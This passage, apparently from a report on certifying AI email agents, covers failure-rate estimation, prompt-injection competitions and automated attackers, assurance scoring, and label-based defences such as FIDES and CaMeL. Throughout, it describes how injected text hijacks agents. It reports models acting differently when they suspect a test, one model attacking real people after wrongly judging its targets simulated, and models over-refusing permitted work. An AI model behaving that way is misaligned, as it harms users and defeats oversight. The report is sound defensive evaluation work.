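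They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

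An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer but not to support a certificate. If the email agent's real failure rate were 1 in 8,760 instead of 1 in 87,600, an attack at 60 messages an hour would take six days on average instead of two months, and would score 1 point for time instead of about 10. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers do not adapt.

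Angell and colleagues replace the handpicked sentence with any output a judge considers harmful. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that fails often, sample from it, and weight each harmful output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This technique, *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing and could measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a laboratory could use it only with the model maker's help.

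Their estimates also show that a model's failure rate on one message is a poor guide to its failure rate on similar messages. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 answered harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Kim and colleagues achieved a larger reduction in testing on mathematics problems. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million samples with direct testing. Their method learns which names and numbers cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects for the imbalance, which reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. But it needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem that produced too few. It also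 needs a complete list of the possible inputs, which exists for a problem template but not for email.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs neither the weights nor a list. It generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the most severe responses, searches near those for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, RareTrap estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Length suits this method because an answer can be a little too long, so the search can look for longer ones nearby. An agent either forwards a bank letter or doesn't, so a tester would have to invent a score for near misses. Eshra and colleagues caution that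 their probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of this last kind with the rates measured after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 types of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations over four releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

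Real conversations were also harder to mistake for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a million independent trials can give a precise failure rate that doesn't apply to real use. Simulated deployment reduces that problem, but it measures only what ordinary users encounter. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among one million.

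### Limits from software reliability theory

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

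They also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires a new, long failure-free run. The same applies if the email agent's maker retrains the model after every successful injection.

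The email agent's target is much less demanding than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli allow that engineers may be able to measure even extreme reliability if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A laboratory that runs 100 copies of the agent and spends ten seconds on each message can finish 263,000 tests in about seven hours.

The target becomes harder to meet as more people use the agent. Suppose a million people use it, each receives one injected message a day, and the maker wants no more than one successful injection a year. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 365 million, and showing that it is takes 1.1 billion clean tests. A laboratory running 10,000 copies of the agent could finish them in about two weeks. But it could not write a billion injections different enough to count as independent, and the calculation with families showed that variants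 of the same few hundred ideas are no substitute for independent tests.

### What belief before testing can add

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. The chance of lasting as long again is one half. Applied to refusals, 263,000 in a row would leave an even chance of at least one failure in the next 263,000. To be much more confident than that, the observer needs a good reason to trust the product before the test begins.

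*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor make such reasons explicit without giving more detail than they can defend. A normal Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few people could justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the conservative version requires only a few beliefs and then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

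Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the email agent's failure rate is at most ε. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the target b. After n independent refusals, confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose b is 1 in 87,600 and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε needs about 73,000 tests without a failure to reach 95% confidence that it is at most b. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 287,000, and one who starts out 10% sure needs about 500,000.

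The first assessor needs far fewer tests, but the evidence for a refusal doesn't justify starting out 90% sure. It includes neither the physics that supports claims about a noise source nor the design documents available for ordinary software. A record of similar models that maintained their refusal rates in use might eventually justify that confidence.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests whose results may be correlated, as with families of injections. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which buyers may find easier to use than a bound on a rate. These methods keep an assessor from claiming too much, but they add no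 evidence beyond the test results.

### A bound for one distribution

All of these calculations concern messages drawn from D, the distribution that the laboratory chose. An attacker draws from some other distribution, A. If no message is more than w times as likely under A as under D, then

R(A) ≤ w × R(D).

This extends a bound to attackers who behave roughly as the laboratory assumed. The encoded instructions in the earlier example made up 1% of the test messages, so w is 100 and the guarantee is 100 times weaker against an attacker who uses only encoded instructions. The laboratory can reduce this loss by setting a separate bound for each technique, as FIDO does for each species of fake, but each technique then needs its own full set of tests.

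If an attacker has found one message that works and sends only that message, w is one divided by the probability that the laboratory would have drawn it. For a paragraph of ordinary prose, w is extremely large, and if the test set could never have contained the message, w is infinite. The inequality then allows a failure rate of 100%, however many tests the agent has passed.

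## What adversarial testing shows about refusals in deployed agents

The protection a refusal gives depends on how hard it is to find a message that gets past it. Developers, government institutes and public competitions have tested this with fixed sets of known attacks and with people or programs that search for new ones. The two methods can produce failure rates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

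### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection competition with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They count as adaptive attackers because they could watch the agent's response, change their text and try again.

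Adversarial attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini failed at least once in each of the 37 scored scenarios, and Opus failed at least once in 13 of them.

In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the action and hid it from the user. The draft requirement for the email agent is stricter, because forwarding the bank letters breaks it even if the agent tells the user afterwards. When the action alone counted as success, the rate was about 16% for Gemini and between 1% and 3% for the more robust models, roughly two to four times the published figures. On the other hand, participants knew more about the victim's conversation than a stranger usually would.

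The failures were concentrated in certain attacks. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. By comparison, the average attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 1 in 200 chance of success. The 44 rerun attacks that had beaten Opus also worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. One participant's nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These results are much closer to agent B, whose few bad messages always work, than to agent A.

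### Known attacks and a searching attacker

Gray Swan also collects attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It chose attacks that tended to work on several models. Anthropic reports results on this benchmark in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results published with the model. A single attempt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the other models.

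These results are good, but they come from old attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can create "a false sense of security", so it also tests with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it on new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks. Claude Opus 5 obeyed 2.68% of the older version's attempts and 90.93% of the newer version's, in the same 40 scenarios with the same settings.

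The gap is even wider for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content and hand some requests to older models, usually Opus 4.8. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that an older model handled, or 0.06%. With the older Shade, the success rate on requests that Opus 4.8 handled was 9.77%. With the newer Shade, it was almost nine in ten, going by Anthropic's totals. The benchmark and Shade use different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a factor of more than a thousand.

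In the newer Shade test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier that decided which requests the model received may partly explain this result, since the requests it let through may have been easier to refuse. A buyer gets both Fable 5.1 and the model that answers the remaining requests, and an attacker needs to beat only one of them.

Anthropic rightly calls the newer Shade test highly permissive, because few real attackers can train on the exact task their victim will be doing. But a determined attacker with a subscription could also train against the specific model they were targeting, and Gray Swan did not retrain Shade against the models being tested.

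OpenAI uses its own attack program, GPT-Red, which it trained by self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. On indirect attacks, the kind the email agent faces, its failure rate averaged 3.77%. These figures are not meaningfully comparable with Anthropic's because the attackers and scenarios differ. The technology outlet VentureBeat pointed out a similar mismatch in the spring, when OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of connection and gave a score in which higher was better.

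### One attempt and many

The number of attempts matters nearly as much as the attacker. In the table, "off" and "on" show whether Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection were active. These safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material and, for the browser, a classifier that checks the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Successful attempts, off / on | Scenarios with at least one success, off / on |
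|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Older Shade | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Newer Shade | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Shade | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 |
| Browser, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 |

Against the newer Shade, the safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but kept only two of 38 scenarios from being breached. At the remaining 12.8% success rate, an attacker needs about eight attempts on average. The safeguards would therefore hardly help an operator who never checks for suspicious messages, but would help one who blocks a sender after two or three of them.

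The zero in the last row should be interpreted cautiously. It covers 1,100 attempts, but the ten attempts in each scenario are closely related. If only the 110 scenarios count as independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.7%. The test also reused attacks that had worked on an older model, without adapting them to the safeguards.

Older results show that the success rate for a single attempt is a poor predictor of the result of many attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark in late 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Evidently, some scenarios withstood repeated attacks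 while others failed after a few attempts.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Fable 5.1's 0.07% looks like progress in that setting, assuming the attackers were about equally strong. In coding, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. A few months later, the newer Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, so a perfect score against one attacker does not show that a model will resist a better one.

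A test can also run in the wrong configuration. Gray Swan found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures. The same error in a certification would mean that the laboratory had tested something other than the evaluated configuration.

### Harmful requests from the user

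Agents also have to refuse harmful requests from users themselves. To test this, Anthropic mostly uses fixed prompts that nobody adapts, and it runs the model without its production safeguards.

On single requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave responses that graders considered harmful 5.33% of the time. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product, the rate fell to 0.47%. The grading is deliberately strict and counts as harmful some answers that discouraged the harm but gave too much detail. Because a few paragraphs of instructions changed the rate this much, a certificate for either the model alone or the product would not describe the other.

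The model fails to refuse harmful requests more often when it acts as an agent. Anthropic gave it 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and it failed to refuse 9.7% of the time. It also failed to refuse about 14% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, and the failures in both tests did not depend on clever wording.

Outside testers had less success in cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards. One company ran more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. Shade was tested on 200 harmful or borderline topics and extracted useful information on two, both borderline.

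### What the results would score

The Common Criteria's points table can rate such attacks if the effort behind them is known. The ratings below are estimates, and no certification body has issued them. They assume an attacker who has only public knowledge of the product and can practise on a private copy without risk of detection, so knowledge and access both score 0.

When the UK government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in a later one.

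| Result | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Levels the product could still meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (up to two weeks) | 6 (expert) | 0 (standard) | 8 | None |
| AISI's universal jailbreak of the later model | 0 (several hours) | 6 (expert) | 0 (standard) | 6 | None |
| Newer Shade on Fable 5.1, safeguards on | 4 (up to a month, assumed) | 6 (expert) | 4 (specialised) | 14 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |

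The scored rounds of the competition lasted two weeks, so no successful attack can have taken longer. The total drops from 8 to 5 if the finder was only proficient. An evaluator could instead argue that participants had restricted knowledge, since they saw the victim's conversation. That would add 3 points to the 8, and a total of 11 would be a pass at AVA_VAN.1 or 2. This argument is weak for the email agent, because the attacker only has to guess that the owner asks for summaries of new mail.

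AISI's result poses the biggest problem for using the points table. The time an expert needs rose from minutes to hours, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the increase earns no points because both times are under a day. Adding 3 points for restricted knowledge brings the total to 9, one short of a pass. Without those 3 points, the attack would have to take an expert more than two weeks for the system to pass.

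The Shade estimate depends on the most guesswork. Even at 14 points, the product could not reach AVA_VAN.3 because the design documents are missing, so only levels 1 and 2 would be possible. A proficient attacker who could buy the trained program might need only a day. The total would then be 3 + 4 = 7, which is too low to pass at any level.

The estimate is also valid only if no easier attack works. Five attacks succeeded in the 7,124 runs of the fixed benchmark on Fable 5.1, with the injection safeguards off. If their inventors needed no more effort than the participants who beat Opus 4.5, the attacks score about 8. An evaluator would have to check whether any of the five works repeatedly and with the safeguards on. If one did, the product would fail, however well it had resisted Shade.

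### How hard the testers tried

These ratings are uncertain mainly because testers report their effort in different units. The competition counts attempts, while AISI counts hours. Anthropic reports attempts per scenario, but the more important effort went into training Shade beforehand.

The number of attempts an attack takes is a poor measure of how long it takes. Opus 4.5 failed about once in 200 attempts, which would take under two hours at half a minute each, or about 17 hours at five minutes each. The product would fail certification in either case, but for a product close to the threshold, the assumed time per attempt could decide the result.

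Participants' skill is even harder to compare. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, and that people moved freely between models and scenarios. Most models had a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160, which makes the ranking of models more credible than the success rates themselves. The rates might have been higher with better-paid attackers, since the prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace until the end, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

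### Models that suspect a test

A model might also refuse during a test because it recognises the test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI also found models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

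A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit and found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect of this suspicion.

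Models that suspect a test can behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. A certification laboratory could reasonably do the same and count a forwarded bank letter as a failure even if the agent thought the bank was fictional.

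OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

The problem may be somewhat smaller for prompt injection than in the alignment tests that produced AISI's 96% figure. An injected instruction looks suspicious in a real mailbox too, so if that is what puts the agent on its guard, it should be equally guarded in use. The worry is clues that exist only in the laboratory, such as a mailbox with twelve messages or a bank with an invented name. A laboratory could test whether such clues matter by putting the same injections into real mailboxes, with the owners' consent, and comparing the two failure rates.

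### Legitimate requests refused

An agent that refused everything would pass every test described so far. Anthropic therefore pairs its 61 malicious coding requests with 61 that are sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
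| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 almost never refused legitimate work but let through more malicious requests than the other models tested. Anthropic acknowledged at release that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off is not fixed, since Mythos 5 refused malicious requests as reliably as Sonnet 5 with about a third as many failures on permitted requests. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

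In ordinary conversation, refusals of benign requests are now rare. Fable 5.1 refused no benign requests about sensitive subjects when it had no system prompt, and 0.34% of them in the chat product. By comparison, FIDO can certify a fingerprint reader that rejects its owner almost 5% of the time.

Those figures don't cover the safeguards against injection, and Anthropic's injection tables include only attacks. False alarms could easily be the larger nuisance for the email agent's owner. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages. An owner who receives 50 a day loses one every two days. If one message in 10,000 contains an injection, the classifier blocks about 100 legitimate messages for every attack it stops, and the owner may well switch it off.

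## Certifying the software around the model instead

The email agent's maker could treat the model as untrusted and ask the laboratory to certify only the ordinary code that limits what the model can do. This approach gives refusals *no credit*, which means assuming that they always fail and checking whether the agent still meets its security requirements. If it does, nobody has to run 263,000 tests or explain how a file of weights produces a refusal.

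### The official case for distrusting the model

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before the user's text goes in, so the database never treats that text as an instruction.

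A language model has no equivalent structure to fix, because nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the owner's request and the stranger's paragraph. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. The post recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. It also endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the email agent could not send email freely after reading a stranger's message.

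In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, but their practical advice is similar. They argue that databases became safe through structure rather than better detection of hostile text. Since everyday language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, they conclude that the structure has to be outside the model.

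Other agencies also recommend limits outside the model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), its edition of the joint guidance from six agencies, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out an agent that can read bank letters. According to Paganini's *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends sandboxing and explicit user confirmation. BSI also recommends filters and carefully written system prompts, and presents all of these as layers that make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity.

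### How labels stop a forwarded bank letter

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which code labels data and passes the labels on whenever the agent combines or rewrites it.

In the email agent, the process starts when the mail tool fetches a message. Code around the tool gives the message two labels. The first records whether the text is trusted, and mail from outside is marked untrusted. The second lists who may read the message, which for an email is its sender and recipients. The bank letter's readers are {owner, bank}, and the stranger's message has {owner, stranger}.

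If the model then writes a text z based on x and y, the code labels z as untrusted if either source is untrusted, and sets

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A summary of both messages is therefore untrusted, and only the owner may read it. The code treats both messages as having influenced the model, without checking whether they did.

Suppose the model obeys the stranger's paragraph and asks the sending tool to forward the bank letter to an outside address. Before the tool runs, the code applies a rule that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use for tools that send data out:

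send d to recipients R only if the request came from a trusted context, or R ⊆ readers(d).

The context is untrusted because it contains the stranger's message, and the outside address is not among the letter's readers. The code blocks the request regardless of the model's justification.

This rule also handles the case of the new accountant, which a permission check based on addresses alone could not. If the owner types the accountant's address and asks the agent to forward the letter, the request comes from a trusted context, so the code allows it.

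A single outside message makes an agent's whole context untrusted, so an agent that read all the mail directly would soon be unable to do much. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables and shows the planning model only their names. A second, *quarantined* model with no tools reads the text and puts its summary in another variable. An injection can distort that summary but cannot trigger a tool call. If the planner's next step depends on what a message contains, such as whether it proposes a meeting, the quarantined model can return just yes or no, which limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

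### What the published designs achieve

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. Its planning model writes a short program from the owner's request alone. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated user tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL alongside its own design. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model, which is the natural test for a design that does not count the model's refusals as protection. Narisetty and colleagues used a small open model to test Progent, which checks each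 tool call against a list of privileges.

| Design and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original results | None of the kind it is designed to stop | 77%, against 84% without it |
| CaMeL, rerun by *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30%, against 61% for SecureClaw |
| FIDES, banking tasks only | None | 53%, against 99% for an unprotected agent |
| *Bounded Agents* | No data theft, with the model compromised | 13.9 points fewer, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
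| Progent, small open model | 4.2%, against 25.8% without it | 27%, against 45% without it |

The policy checks matter more than the rest of the design. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks in place, once Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

The drop in completed tasks varies widely. The two CaMeL results come from different test set-ups, so they are not directly comparable, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. The size of the drop depends largely on how often a task requires the agent to act on what it reads. By Costa and colleagues' count, such tasks make up 5% of the office tasks but about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Some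 of the failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. Products often make the user approve every consequential action, and benchmarks ignore that burden. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent under such a rule finished only 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval. FIDES finished 50%, and Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, finished 59%. Prudentia tells the planner the policies in advance so that it can avoid violating them.

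Later designs handle more complicated agents. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels across requests, so an injection the email agent saves to memory on Monday is still labeled untrusted on Friday. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and finds that developers must document every tool's output format in advance, because the planner writes its program before seeing any output.

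Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for these designs comes from tests against fixed sets of attacks. Many model-based defences also looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted to them. The researchers' own adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, but they caution that it may have been weak.

Statistically, 0 successes in 629 attacks would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.5% for attacks like those in the benchmark. An evaluator can also read a policy check's code, which gives a stronger reason for confidence than the test result.

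### Requirements and assurance levels

The functional catalogue of the Common Criteria (2022) has families of requirements that fit each part of this code:

| What the code does | Family of functional requirements |
|---|---|
| Labels mail as it arrives | Import from outside the TOE (FDP_ITC) |
| Passes labels on and checks them before sending | Information flow control (FDP_IFC and FDP_IFF) |
| Limits the tools and folders the agent can use | Access control (FDP_ACC and FDP_ACF) |
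| Records blocked and approved messages | Audit data generation (FAU_GEN) |

For each access control policy, the security target names the subjects, objects and operations that the policy governs. Access control alone could not express the draft requirement for the email agent, but information flow control can, because its rules can depend on labels:

> The sending tool shall reject a message if the request to send it came from an untrusted context and at least one recipient is not authorised to read its contents.

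An evaluator can test this requirement without a language model by using a script that asks for forbidden messages. The context is either trusted or untrusted, and the recipients are either all authorised or not. This gives four cases, a kind of grouping that refusals lack. The code should block one case and allow the other three.

It is harder to evaluate whether the labels always follow the data. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. The first occurs because CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program assigns it a new value. A program can reveal whether an account balance exceeds some figure by skipping an assignment, because the variable that carries the answer keeps its public label. The second is in the ordinary code that retries a failed plan. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

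FIDES guarantees less than its benchmark results might suggest. It controls direct flows of data, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about what it has read. The security target would have to explicitly exclude such hidden channels or claim the catalogue's stricter requirements for them.

If the maker fixes leaks like these, EAL4 looks realistic. The maker can supply source code and a modular design that show how the check works, and does not have to do the same for the model because the model is not one of the security functions. The vulnerability analysis at EAL4 would also qualify the agent for a "high" certificate under the European scheme.

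Higher levels are conceivable because the maker can state a policy about labels mathematically. Nikolaou and colleagues write one such policy in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the formula forbids any plan that could send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. The software checks each plan against such formulas before any tool runs. It handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

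Garby and colleagues went further and built an agent on an interpreter whose security properties they proved with the proof checker Lean. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proofs cover how the interpreter handles labels, but an attacker can still benefit from an action that the policy permits. The proofs are still similar to the kind of evidence required at EAL6 and EAL7. A policy check on a few tools might also be narrow enough for EAL7.

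### Composite evaluation

The company that writes the policy check may not be the one that builds the email agent. The Common Criteria provide for this with *composite evaluation*, which is often used for bank cards. One laboratory certifies the chip, and a second evaluation covers the payment application together with the chip it runs on. The second evaluator reuses the chip's results instead of evaluating the chip again.

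The full technical report on the chip is confidential, so the first laboratory prepares a version for the second evaluator. This version describes the attacks the laboratory tried and the conditions the application must meet. The second evaluator checks that the application meets those conditions and then attacks the combined product. The combined product cannot receive a higher assurance level than the chip has.

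For the email agent, the certified base would be the code that tracks labels and checks policies. The dependent part would be everything the agent's maker adds to it, including the mail tool, the policies and the model. The base might come with the conditions that every tool call passes through the check and that all outside text arrives with an untrusted label. A mail tool that failed to label attachments would violate the second condition, and the composite evaluation should detect this even though the base works as certified.

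The composite route would let many agent makers share one certified base, whereas multi-assurance evaluation covers a single product. It would not make the model's refusals easier to evaluate, and the makers still could not claim credit for them.

### What the code cannot prevent

A policy check can stop the agent from sending a bank letter to a stranger, but not from sending a misleading reply to the owner's accountant. If an injected paragraph leads the quarantined model to write that an invoice is already paid, and the accountant is an authorised reader, the check allows the reply. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a mild case from AgentDojo. An attacker had planted a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but repeated the planted recommendation when it quoted the reviews, and its policy permitted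 this. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL is explicitly not meant to prevent such attacks.

The labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. If the owner pastes a paragraph from a stranger's website into a request, the code treats it as the owner's words. Narisetty and colleagues say that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, and that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign labels.

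Some useful tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text. If a colleague emails a list of ten things to do, the owner can approve each action separately or endorse the whole email once. Prudentia offers the second option to reduce interruptions. But if an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the list, a hurried owner may endorse that too.

The sending rule still relies partly on the model. It allows any request from a trusted context, on the assumption that a planner that has read only the owner's words will do what the owner asked. FIDES and CaMeL both treat the planning model as trusted in this sense. But a planner that misread the request or invented an address could still send the bank letter to the wrong person. A certificate that didn't rely on the model at all would have to drop that half of the rule, and the owner would then have to approve the message to the new accountant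 by hand.

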